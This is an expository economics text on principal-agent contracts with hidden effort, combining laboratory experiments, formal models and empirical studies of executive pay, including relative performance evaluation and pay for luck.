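Principals may not need a joint contract to benefit from sharing outcomes. Costa Lima, Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Information alliance in common agency*, study two principals with independent projects and a common agent, and find that a principal gains by telling the other how her own project turned out. Bhaskar and colleagues note that when each project has two actions and two outcomes, the best equilibrium after such sharing gives the principals as much as full cooperation. However, they assume that the principals' values are known and that the principals maximize their joint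 profit. In their setting, sharing outcomes lowers the cost of motivating the agent, but their result does not show that the principals would report private values honestly.

### When efficiency is only approximate

If a setting fails the test, one might settle for a truthful contract that satisfies limited liability and participation and comes close to the highest possible welfare. Alon and colleagues left open how close such contracts can come.

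No fixed share of the possible welfare is achievable in every setting. In the earlier example of the agent with three levels of effort, suppose failure is worth nothing and the principal might value success at anything from 0 to 100. The contract cannot charge a principal that reports zero, so the agent earns nothing and chooses the lowest effort, which succeeds one time in a hundred. A principal that values success at 100 can therefore always get an average of 1 by reporting zero.

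If payments can't be negative, inducing either of the higher levels of effort would leave this principal with at most 0.89. A contract that makes the principal truthful must therefore induce the lowest effort. Welfare is then only 1 out of a possible 2.6, as with first-price bids, and this share of the possible welfare falls toward zero as the number of effort levels grows. So any general guarantee must get weaker as the agent has more actions to choose from.

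Stronger guarantees are possible with one principal and many agents. Inspired by work on common agency, Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2025) study this case in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts*. Each agent either works or shirks, and the principal pays those who work a share of the project's value. The shares cannot add up to more than the whole, which limits the teams the principal can motivate. If each worker adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one, the principal can keep at least a fifth of the highest welfare any such team produces, however many agents there are. If workers instead make one another more productive, the principal's best profit can be an arbitrarily small share of that welfare.

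## Laboratory experiments on hidden effort

The theorems describe what people will do if they can work out the consequences of a contract and care only about their own payoffs. It is hard to check whether people behave this way using records from real firms, because a researcher usually knows no more about the agent's effort than the principal does. Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, give this as a reason to study the problem in a laboratory. An experimenter sets the cost of effort and the probabilities, and also decides what each person sees. Some pairs can therefore be given a job with hidden effort, and others the same job with effort that the contract can enforce. Comparing the two groups shows how much is lost when effort is hidden.

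### Which contracts people write

*Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden* (Keser and Willinger, 2000) reports an early experiment in which some subjects, the principals, offered contracts and others, the agents, chose a hidden action. The agents mostly chose the action that maximized their expected profit, but the principals did not offer the contracts that the theory predicts. Their offers followed rules of thumb under which the agent earned at least as much after the better outcome as after the worse one, never risked a loss, and made no more net profit than the principal.

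Protecting the agent from any loss can be expensive. Limited liability alone raised the owner's average payment for the risk-neutral repairer's care from 2 to 3. If the payment after a bad year must also cover the repairer's cost of care, which is 2, the owner has to pay 6 after a good year and 2 after a bad one, or 5 on average.

Keser and Willinger had no treatment with enforceable effort, so their results can't show how much it matters that effort is hidden. Hoppe and Schmitz included one in their experiment with 754 students in Cologne, who each played once with an anonymous partner. The principal's revenue was 14 if the agent did nothing. The agent could instead roll a die at a cost of 4, which raised revenue to 26 unless the die came up 1. Rolling was efficient because it added 10 to revenue on average. The two bargained over the contract through alternating offers, and each got 5 if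 either broke off the talks.

An agent whose effort is hidden gains by rolling only if pay is at least 4.8 higher after the good outcome. Risk-neutral pairs can write such a contract and still divide the gains as they like. In half of the treatments, however, only the principal learned the revenue, so pay could not depend on it. A selfish agent never rolls under a flat wage.

The table gives the share of pairs in which the agent rolled, out of 46 to 48 pairs per treatment. In theory, the share should be 100% in every treatment except the two that combine hidden effort with a flat wage, where it should be zero.

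| | Pay can depend on revenue | Flat wage only |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden effort, no messages | 61% | 6% |
| Hidden effort, with messages | 81% | 40% |
| Enforceable effort, no messages | 81% | 70% |
| Enforceable effort, with messages | 87% | 65% |

The predicted choice was the most common one in all eight treatments. But only 61% of agents rolled, although the theory predicted that all would, and this was significantly below the 81% who rolled when the contract could require it. Poor contracts explain most of the shortfall. Of the 18 pairs without a roll, 3 reached no agreement, 10 signed a contract under which rolling did not raise the agent's expected payoff, and only 5 had an agent who would have gained by rolling. As in Keser and Willinger's experiment, the agents mostly responded to their incentives, and the contracts departed from the theory more than the agents' choices did.

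When pairs could exchange written messages, the shares with hidden and enforceable effort no longer differed significantly. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that, without messages, the principal is unsure whether the agent will realize that rolling pays. The contracts fit this explanation. Without messages, the most common contract paid 15 after the good outcome and 7 after the bad one, so rolling raised the agent's expected payoff from 7 to about 9.67. With messages, the most common contract paid 15 and 9, and a principal needs more confidence in the agent to sign it because rolling raises the expected payoff only from 9 to 10.

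Messages also helped when only a flat wage was possible, even though the agent then always saved 4 by not rolling. With messages, 53% of contracts paid at least 10, compared with 22.5% without them. At a wage of 14, eight of nine agents rolled. About two thirds of the conversations followed by a roll included a promise, compared with almost none of the others.

Hoppe and Schmitz attribute the extra effort to people's guilt about breaking a promise, as Charness and Dufwenberg did in 2006 after an experiment with a fixed wage of 14. The messages did cause some of the extra effort, because the experimenters decided which pairs could send them. But subjects chose whether to make promises, and those who already meant to exert effort may have been more willing to promise.

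### Varying what a signal reveals

Hoppe and Schmitz's contracts could use either very strong evidence (revenue of 26 proves that the agent rolled) or none (a flat wage). Holmström's theorem implies that even a weakly informative signal should affect pay, if only slightly. A direct test would keep the job the same, add a record like that of the power surges, and vary how much the record reveals about effort. No experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have done this.

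In its review of earlier experiments, *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) describes one by Rubin and Sheremeta (2015), in which noise between effort and outcome made people less inclined to return a favor. That experiment comes close to testing the theorem, but it studied how people respond to one another rather than the terms of a contract.

### Punishment for bad luck

The other half of Holmström's theorem is that pay should ignore a signal that adds no information about the action. Brownback and Kuhn tested something similar by showing principals exactly how much effort the agent had made, so that the outcome provided no further evidence of it. People who still judge the agent by the outcome show what psychologists call *outcome bias*.

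In the main experiment, 266 students at two American universities played 13 rounds with changing partners. The principal started with \$7 and won \$6 more if a die showed a winning number. One number always won. The agent started with \$13 and could buy up to four more winning numbers for the principal, at \$0.50 each. Each number raised the principal's average winnings by \$1, so it was efficient to buy all four. The principal saw how many the agent had bought and could then take up to \$4 from the agent, paying \$0.25 for each dollar taken.

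Agents bought about two numbers on average, and principals often paid to punish them, though selfish people would do neither. Among the 33 principals who saw the roll before deciding, a win reduced the punishment by \$0.67, or about a third, for the same number of purchases. Each purchased number reduced it by \$0.36, so a win lowered the punishment almost as much as buying two more numbers.

Other principals had to decide before they saw the roll, and they reduced the punishment by \$0.57 for each purchased number. This suggests that knowing about luck makes people respond less to effort, but the evidence is weak. The difference between \$0.36 and \$0.57 has a p-value of 0.08, or 0.13 in an analysis that allows for differences between sessions.

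Punishing the wrong people can also do harm. Each extra dollar of punishment led agents who had bought fewer than four numbers to buy 0.12 more in the next round, but it led those who had bought all four to buy 0.19 fewer.

Few principals tried to avoid the bias. When they could choose whether to see the roll before deciding on a punishment, nearly 90% looked if it was free, and 30% looked even if it cost \$0.25. Agents seemed to understand the bias better. When they controlled the information, they revealed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay \$0.25 to reveal a win.

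Principals may punish more after a loss because they are disappointed or because they resent being poorer than the agent. To test these explanations, Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online to decide on punishments as outsiders, who had no stake in the roll and were always poorer than both players. They still punished \$0.28 less after a win and \$0.20 less for each purchased number. A win therefore reduced punishment as much as 1.4 purchased numbers did, which neither disappointment nor resentment can easily explain.

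Brownback and Kuhn favor another explanation, that people believe lucky agents are more hardworking. They showed 100 other outsiders an agent's purchases and result from one round, and asked them to guess the agent's average purchases over all 13 rounds. A win raised the guess by 0.16, even though the roll provided no further information about the agent.

However, this effect seems too small to explain the punishments. Each number bought in the round outsiders saw raised their guess by 0.46, so a win changed the guess about a third as much as a purchased number did. If outsiders punished agents only for the character they inferred, a win should also have changed punishment about a third as much as a purchased number did, but its relative effect was four times as large.

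Gurdal and colleagues (2013) suggest that people may be carrying over a habit from ordinary life, where effort is usually hard to see and a bad outcome is some evidence that it was low. Several other experiments have found outcome bias, although McCabe and colleagues (2003) found that people responded only to intentions.

Brownback and Kuhn's principals chose the punishment after the event, whereas Holmström's theorem concerns contracts fixed in advance. Someone who blames an agent for bad luck might still leave luck out of a written contract.

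Outcome bias can also lead agents to make worse choices, according to a model by the economist Moritz Loewenfeld. Suppose an adviser chooses between two investments, and three market conditions are equally likely. Investment A pays 4, 1 and 2 in these conditions, while B pays 1, 2 and 3. A is better for any client, because it offers equal chances of 1, 2 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3. But B pays more in two of the three conditions, so the adviser should choose B if clients reward the adviser for picking the investment that turned out better.

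### Bidding against other principals

In *Games played through agents in the laboratory*, Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb (2020) tested Prat and Rustichini's model, in which several principals bid for the actions of several agents. People played the principals and computers played the agents, so the results depend only on how the principals bid. In a 2016 version of the paper, Ensthaler and colleagues report that the theory fits the data very well. Most offers led to the efficient outcome, but offers in some treatments were lower than predicted.

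An outcome can be efficient even if the offers are too low. The reform that needs two officials' approval is worth 3 to its supporters. If blocking it is worth 1 to the opponents, the supporters should offer each official 1. If they offer only 0.80, the opponents could block the reform by paying one official slightly more, but it still passes if they don't try. The efficient outcomes therefore support the theory less strongly than offers of the predicted size would. Ensthaler and colleagues analyze the low offers with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often.

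Principals may do worse when efficiency requires more complicated offers. *Common Agency and Computational Complexity* calls an equilibrium *natural* if each principal offers money for at most one action. Such an equilibrium always exists and is much easier to compute than a truthful one, in which a principal may need to offer payments for many actions. The inefficient equilibrium in which two clients bid only for the freelancer's whole week is natural.

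Prat and Rustichini's model has neither hidden effort nor private valuations, so its success in the laboratory provides no evidence about whether clients would report honestly under the contracts that Alon and colleagues designed.

### Small stakes, risk and fairness

Effort in these experiments is a sum of money that the agent gives up. This makes the cost of effort exact but leaves out how people feel about dull, tiring or enjoyable work. The sums are also small. Hoppe and Schmitz's subjects earned an average of 13.44 euros for up to an hour, including 5 euros for turning up. Higher stakes might change behavior. Brownback and Kuhn note that, in Gurdal and colleagues' experiment, the effect of luck weakened when it cost people more to reward or punish.

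Small stakes are a particular problem for testing Holmström's model because in that model the cost of hidden effort comes from risk. Under the contract that pays 15 or 9, an agent who rolls gains about 11 or 5 euros after the cost of rolling. Suppose this agent has 1,000 euros and utility $2\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is total wealth. The agent would give up only about an eighth of a cent to receive the average gain for certain. The theory therefore predicts that agents will be nearly risk-neutral at these stakes.

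When a contract could require a roll but had to pay a flat wage, the principal carried all the risk. A wage of 14 would have split the expected gains equally, but the most common wage for a roll was 12. Hoppe and Schmitz interpret the lower wage as compensation for risk. There is some support for this in the subjects' conversations, since risk came up in 39% of them, compared with 13% when pay could depend on revenue. But a principal with the same wealth and utility function would need only about half a cent to accept the risk, and the lower wage gave the principal an extra 2 euros.

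Fairness could also explain the lower wage. At a wage of 14, a bad roll leaves the principal with nothing and the agent with 10, and a lower wage makes this result less unequal. The contract that pays 15 or 9 is just as hard to interpret, because it leaves each person with 11 after a good roll and 5 after a bad one. A pair might choose it either to share risk or to get equal payoffs.

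## What real pay contracts show

Chief executives have far more at stake than laboratory subjects, and public companies in the United States must publish their pay. Economists have therefore used executive pay for many of their tests of Holmström's informativeness principle. In most of these tests, they check whether an executive's pay depends on how rival firms performed.

### Why rivals' results should affect pay

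Suppose two firms in the same industry have the results

$$x_1 = a_1 + \theta + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = a_2 + \theta + \varepsilon_2,$$

where $\theta$ is luck that both firms share, such as demand for their product, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are each firm's own luck. All three are independent, average zero and follow bell curves. The first executive has no influence on $x_2$. But a good year at the rival suggests that $\theta$ was high, so $x_2$ helps to show how much of $x_1$ came from effort, as the record of power surges did for the repairer. The theorem implies that the first executive's pay should depend on $x_2$, which economists call *relative performance evaluation*.

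To find out how much, consider the linear contract

$$s = w_0 + \alpha\,(x_1 - b\,x_2).$$

Because $x_2$ does not depend on the first executive's effort, $b$ has no effect on the incentive to work. It affects only the risk, so the best $b$ minimizes the variance of $x_1 - b\,x_2$. If the shared luck has variance $\sigma_\theta^2$ and each firm's own luck has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, that variance is $\sigma_\theta^2(1-b)^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2(1+b^2)$, and it is lowest at

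$$b = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

With variances of 3 for shared luck and 1 for own luck, $b$ is 0.75, and the comparison reduces the variance from 4 to 1.75. Subtracting the rival's whole result would leave a variance of 2, because it adds the rival's own luck to the executive's pay. If shared luck had a variance of only 0.5, subtracting the whole result would raise the variance from 1.5 to 2, so ignoring the rival would be better.

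More rivals make the comparison more accurate. With ten rivals, the best weight on their average result is 0.97, and the variance falls to about 1.10. When luck is normally distributed, the average contains all the information about shared luck in the ten separate results.

Less risk also makes stronger incentives worthwhile. Let effort cost the executive $c(a)$ in money, and suppose that a risky payment is worth its average minus $r/2$ times its variance, where $r$ measures dislike of risk. The executive works until $c'(a) = \alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ slightly increases effort at the rate $1/c''$, and each extra unit of effort adds $1-\alpha$ to total welfare. It also raises the cost of risk at the rate $r\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the performance measure. The best slope makes the gain and the cost equal:

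$$\frac{1-\alpha}{c''} = r\alpha\sigma^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+r\sigma^2c''}.$$

If $rc''$ is 1/4, comparing the executive with one rival raises the best slope from 0.50 to about 0.70.

### Tests on pay

The model predicts that pay depends less on performance where performance is more volatile, and that firms adjust pay for their rivals' results. In 1999 Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick tested both predictions using data from 1993 to 1996 on the five best-paid executives at each of about 1,500 large American companies. They counted both new pay and changes in the value of the executives' own stock and options.

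The data supported the first prediction. For each \$1,000 that shareholders gained, a typical chief executive gained \$27.60 at the least volatile firm, \$14.52 at a firm of median volatility and \$1.45 at the most volatile. When Aggarwal and Samwick left out volatility, their estimate for a typical chief executive fell to \$3.47, close to an earlier figure of \$3.25 that many economists had considered too small to motivate anyone.

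However, large firms have larger swings in dollar value, and few people can own a large fraction of a large firm, so the pattern may partly reflect firm size. When Aggarwal and Samwick measured returns in percentages, the effect of volatility on chief executives' incentives was small and not statistically significant.

They found little support for the second prediction. In finance, $b$ is the firm's *beta* relative to its industry, or how far the firm's return typically moves when the industry's return moves by one point. Firms with a higher beta should subtract more of the industry's return. In 24 estimates, the adjustment never rose significantly with beta, and in 14 of them Aggarwal and Samwick could reject the full adjustment the theory predicts. This test covered only new pay, which made up about 5% of the typical chief executive's incentives. The rest came from stock and options the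 executive already held, and Aggarwal and Samwick could not tell whether executives' other investments offset that risk.

Earlier evidence had been more favorable. Gibbons and Murphy (1990), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, studied 1,668 chief executives of 1,049 corporations from 1974 to 1986. Among firms with equally good results, executives received smaller raises, and were less likely to keep their jobs, when the industry or the stock market had done better. Firms also seemed to compare executives with the whole market more than with their industry. This is odd if the purpose is to remove shared luck, because firms in the same industry usually share more of it.

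Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, used a more demanding test. They first estimated how much of a firm's performance came from events outside the executive's control, such as changes in oil prices, exchange rates or industry-wide performance. Then they measured how pay responded to that part alone. If firms completely removed the effect of luck from pay, there would be no response. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that pay rose as much with a dollar of profit from luck as with any other dollar.

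Their result and Gibbons and Murphy's can both hold if firms remove only some of the luck from pay. In the example, the best weight of 0.75 exactly offsets the shared luck in the firm's own result, so pay does not move with the rival's result on average. If the firm instead uses a weight of 0.25, the executive still earns less when the rival does well, for a given result of the firm's own, as Gibbons and Murphy found. But when the rival's result is one unit higher, the firm's own result is 0.75 higher on average, so pay rises by $0.5\alpha$ and the executive is still paid for luck.

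The choice of rivals matters too, since comparing a firm with the wrong ones hides any adjustment for shared luck. In *Product Market Peers and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2021), Jayaraman, Milbourn and colleagues grouped firms by product similarity instead of standard industry codes. They found that firms remove part of the shared luck from pay on average, and more of it when they have many close competitors, as the formula for $b$ predicts.

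### Tests on dismissals

A board that fires an executive is usually judging ability, not carrying out a contract meant to induce effort. But luck that the firm shares with others obscures both ability and effort, so the board should adjust the firm's performance for that luck before deciding.

Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, collected 3,365 departures of chief executives from 1993 to 2009 and classified 875 of them as forced. They split each firm's stock return into the part that its industry's return predicted and the remainder. When the industry part fell from its 90th to its 10th percentile, the probability of a forced departure doubled. When judging chief executives, boards disregarded some of the luck that firms share, especially movements of the whole market, but not all of it.

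The effect was large for executives who did worse than their rivals and small for those who did better. Boards could be making a mistake, but Jenter and Kanaan also suggest that a downturn may reveal weaknesses that are hidden in good times, or call for different skills. Executives in an industry with few firms may also affect their rivals' results, which would make them partly responsible for the industry's performance.

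Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, dispute the finding itself. Firms rarely announce that they have fired someone, so researchers rely on press reports and often count other departures as forced only if the executive is under 60. Journalists may be more likely to call a departure forced when results are bad, which would make firings appear related to industry performance even if they were not. Extreme stock returns can also dominate the estimates. Fee and colleagues varied the definition of a forced departure and replaced raw returns with logarithms or percentile ranks. They found no convincing evidence in almost all of their models that industry returns affect departures on their own. The effect of the firm's own performance remained after every change, so the evidence that boards respond to performance is much stronger than the evidence that they respond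 to luck.

### Contracts that name the rivals

Many contracts now state how the firm's performance will be compared with that of other companies, so researchers no longer have to infer every comparison from pay. The usual measure is *total shareholder return*, the change in the share price plus dividends. A typical plan promises the executive a number of shares and adjusts that number after three years according to how the firm's return ranks against those of a specified group of companies.

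FW Cook's *2018 top 250 report* found that 39% of the 250 largest American companies used shareholder return in long-term pay in 2010, and 58% did by 2018. Nearly all of them measured it against other companies. Equilar's *Executive Incentive Plans* (2026) found such a measure in 70.4% of long-term plans for chief executives at 500 large companies. Meridian's *2025 Corporate Governance & Incentive Design Survey* (2025) found one at 80% of the 200 companies it covered, with an average weight of 54% in the plan. The surveys cover different companies, but they show that relative pay is no longer rare.

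The theorem predicts such clauses, but firms may have other reasons for them. Cohen, Kohn and Chiu (2025), in *2025 Top 250 Report*, attribute some design choices to pressure from investors and proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how shareholders should vote. Beating rivals may also be evidence of talent, in which case a relative award helps keep executives whom other firms would like to hire.

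Several features of the plans also conflict with the aim of removing luck. *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design* (2025) reports that a third of companies limit the award when shareholders have lost money, however well the firm ranked. Under most of these limits, an executive whose shareholders lose 5% while rivals' shareholders lose 30% can earn no more than the target amount, so the award again depends on luck that the firms share. The limit may reflect shareholders' dislike of large awards in bad years, much as experimental subjects punished agents for an unlucky roll.

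Cohen and colleagues report that some companies now use relative return only to adjust an award based on other measures, which weakens its effect. They suggest that these companies are reluctant to base pay on something executives cannot fully control. Holmström rejected this controllability principle, since removing shared luck gives executives more control over their pay.

Some executive pay also involves no comparison. Shares that executives receive just for staying with the firm rise and fall with the market. According to FW Cook's *Insights*, ISS, a leading proxy adviser, became more flexible about such awards in November 2025 if executives must wait long enough to receive or sell the shares.

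### Pay for luck as a sign of power

Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in their 2004 book *Pay without Performance* that executives largely set their own pay. Executives influence who sits on the board that is supposed to bargain with them on behalf of shareholders, and directors gain little from a confrontation over money that isn't theirs. Public outrage is then the main limit on pay, so executives prefer forms of pay that look like rewards for performance but do not require much of it. One example is an ordinary stock option, which gives the right to buy shares at a fixed price and so pays off when the whole market rises.

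Pay for luck is unusually good evidence for this view because anyone can look up the price of oil or an industry's stock return, so the cost of information cannot explain why a board ignores them. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that better-governed firms, such as those with a large shareholder on the board, paid less for luck. If paying for luck were efficient, stronger owners would have no particular reason to object to it.

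Pay for luck among American firms was also weaker from 2007 to 2016 than from 1997 to 2006. The decline followed new rules that made firms disclose more about performance pay and count options as an expense. One would expect executives who set their own pay to take less once shareholders could see more about it.

This evidence has weaknesses. Firms with a large shareholder may differ in other ways that affect the best contract. Also, until the mid-2000s, accounting rules did not require firms to deduct ordinary options from their profits, but did require them to deduct options whose exercise price moved with an index. Boards that cared about reported profits could have preferred ordinary options for that reason alone.

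The further claim that executives gain from good luck but do not lose from bad luck, which would be hard to justify as an efficient contract, is not robust to reasonable changes in how luck is separated from skill. That separation takes at least nine modeling decisions.

### Pay for luck as part of an efficient contract

In the model of two firms, the executive chooses only how hard to work. Real executives also decide how their firms respond to events. Holmström replied to Bebchuk and Fried that removing all effects of the oil price from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions.

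Suppose the oil price rises and a company's existing wells earn 100 more. The executive could also drill a new well that is profitable only at the higher price and would add 20. If the board treats all 120 as luck and deducts it, the executive gains nothing by drilling. Deducting exactly 100 would remove the luck and keep the incentive, but the board would have to know what the company would have earned without the new well. If it doesn't know, it may do better to deduct less than 100. This is a good argument for removing only part of the luck, but a weaker explanation for pay that responds to lucky dollars as much as to others, because the board in the example could safely deduct most of the 120.

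Relative pay can also encourage the wrong behavior toward rivals. An executive who earns more when competitors do badly has a reason to start a price war that lowers everyone's profits. Aggarwal and Samwick argued that owners may therefore prefer to reward executives for high industry profits, and found stronger rewards of this kind in more competitive industries. Within one firm, basing pay on comparisons between colleagues can discourage them from helping each other or lead them to agree not to work hard.

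Luck may also affect the pay needed to keep an executive. Amore and Schwenen, in *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs*, found that executives whose firms were lucky were more likely to move to a new firm as both chief executive and chairman, and earned more there. An employer that expects such offers has to raise pay after good luck to satisfy the participation constraint. But the lucky executives tended to join firms that few analysts follow and that face little competition, so some of the new employers may have mistaken luck for ability.

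Another explanation concerns bonuses that the board can decide not to pay. An executive will work for such a bonus only if the firm's promise to pay it is credible. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* argues that luck can make these promises easier to keep. A firm that promises a large bonus after a good year and a small one after a bad year may therefore be more credible than one that promises the same bonus in both.

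Finally, removing market luck from pay may be worth little to an executive who can offset it by holding fewer stocks in their own savings.

### When one job has several tasks

Firms could use many signals besides rivals' results. Long-term plans rely mostly on shareholder return, profit, return on investment and revenue, according to the Conference Board's *What Companies Reward*. Most employees in ordinary jobs receive fixed pay. Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested in 1991 that this may be because rewarding one task takes effort away from others.

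Suppose a salesperson can spend each hour on selling or on looking after the firm's reputation, and finds both equally tiring. If the salesperson earns 10 for an hour of selling and 6 for an hour of building reputation, they will only sell. To get both, the firm has to make the two rewards equal. Sales may be easy to measure, but measures of reputation, such as customer complaints, are noisy, and rewarding them strongly exposes the salesperson to a lot of risk, so the firm must weaken both rewards. If it has no measure of reputation at all, the best contract pays nothing extra for sales, even if the firm can measure them perfectly. With fixed pay, the salesperson has no reason to neglect either task, and will still do some work if they find a moderate amount more pleasant than none.

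A related problem arises when people can improve the measure without improving the result. Suppose an executive can raise reported profit either by real work $e_1$ or by manipulating the accounts, $e_2$. The costs to the executive are $e_1^2/2$ and $e_2^2/2$, and only real work has any value to the owners. With a share $\alpha$ of reported profit, the executive chooses $e_1 = e_2 = \alpha$. Total welfare is then

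$$\alpha - \tfrac12\alpha^2 - \tfrac12\alpha^2 = \alpha - \alpha^2,$$

which is highest at $\alpha = 1/2$. Giving the executive the whole profit, which is efficient when a risk-neutral agent has only one task, would reduce welfare to zero because the cost of the manipulation would cancel all the gains. The example contains no luck and no dislike of risk, so weak incentives need neither.

Holmström gives several cases in which strong rewards led to misconduct. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products to customers, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts brought in about \$2.6 million, but the bank paid \$185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned. In Atlanta, where test scores determined rewards for schools, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools.

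Firms can also direct effort by assigning tasks to different people, setting rules or requiring employees to work at the office. A signal left out of the pay formula may therefore still affect the job.

### Why pay is often linear

The basic model usually implies complicated contracts, and when luck follows a bell curve, it implies Mirrlees's extremely rare and severe penalties. Actual contracts are often much simpler, such as a commission on each sale. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that such simple contracts can be optimal if the agent can adjust effort over time.

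A salesperson who receives a bonus for reaching a monthly target may hold back sales for the next month if they reach the target early, or if it is out of reach near the end of the month. A constant commission rate removes the reason to delay, because a sale pays the same in either month.

In the 1987 model, the agent makes either one sale or none in each period and sees all earlier results before choosing effort. The agent has exponential utility, so their dislike of a given risk does not change with wealth, and effort costs money. Past sales therefore don't affect how the agent views the next period, and the principal faces the same problem each time. The best contract pays the same bonus for each sale, so total pay is a linear function of total sales. Pay does not depend on when the sales took place, even though the principal knows this.

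As the periods become very short, total output approaches a normal distribution whose mean the agent controls. The best contract is then linear, with slope $1/(1+r\sigma^2c'')$, whereas Mirrlees found no best contract for the same distribution when the agent chooses effort only once. His penalties for output below a threshold fail here because an agent who can watch the results build up would slack whenever output was safely above the threshold.

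Gabriel Carroll gave a different argument for linear pay in 2015. In his model, the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst possible outcome. Both parties are risk-neutral and payments cannot be negative.

Suppose the owner knows that the repairer can produce 100 for certain at a cost of 25, and offers half the output. The known action gives the repairer $50 - 25 = 25$. The repairer will choose another action only if it gives at least as much, so average pay must be at least 25. Since pay is half of output, the owner is also sure to keep at least 25 on average. Suppose instead that the owner pays 50 whenever output is at least 60. The known action still gives the repairer 25. But if the repairer has a free method that produces 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise, they will use it, and the owner will keep only about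 5 on average.

In general, if the known action produces $X$ on average and costs $c$, a share $\alpha$ guarantees the owner at least

$$(1-\alpha)\left(X-\frac{c}{\alpha}\right).$$

The best share is $\sqrt{c/X}$, which is one half in the example. Carroll proved that no other contract, however complicated, offers a better guarantee than the best linear one. His reasoning also suggests why a principal might ignore informative signals. If the owner paid for fresh sealant, a repairer might apply the sealant and do nothing else.

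Linear contracts explain commissions better than they explain executive pay. Plans with a target and a maximum are not linear, and an executive whose award has already reached its maximum gains nothing from that plan by doing better.

### How to tell these explanations apart

Managerial power and the efficient explanations all predict some pay for luck, so finding more of it does not help decide between them. They differ in where they predict it will occur.

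If Holmström's argument about oil executives explains pay for luck, pay should respond only to luck that requires a decision. The oil price should affect pay at a company that can open or close wells, but much less at one whose output is fixed for years. If managerial power is the explanation, pay should follow the oil price at both. If firms are responding to outside offers, pay for luck should be common among executives whose skills are useful elsewhere and rare among those with firm-specific skills. If firms fear price wars, pay for luck should appear where they compete directly, but not for shocks that affect only one of them.

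The best test would be a change that gave shareholders more power over pay without changing the executive's job, the accounting rules or the market for executives. If pay for luck came from executives' power over their own pay, pay for luck and total pay would both fall, and the firm would do no worse. If it were part of an efficient contract, shareholders would have no reason to remove it, and a law that made them remove it would hurt the firm's performance or force it to pay executives more in other ways to keep them. The new disclosure and expense rules are a less clean test because they changed shareholders' information and the accounting cost of options at about the same time.

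A contract that ignores an informative signal cannot refute Holmström's theorem, because the theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. Such a contract shows at most that the firm is making a mistake, that someone other than the owners is setting the pay, or that the assumptions do not fit the job. Researchers have often treated ignored signals as evidence that pay is inefficient. Chaigneau and colleagues name Bertrand and Mullainathan's study and Bebchuk and Fried's book as examples.

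The assumptions can fail. The signal may reveal a kind of slacking that does not tempt the executive, as scratches on the casing did for the repairer. It may matter only after bad results, when limited liability has already reduced the award to zero. Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem does not give the size of the gain, which may be smaller than the cost of agreeing on a list of rivals and defending it to shareholders. The board may also use the signal later, when it decides on a promotion, dismissal or bonus outside the written formula.
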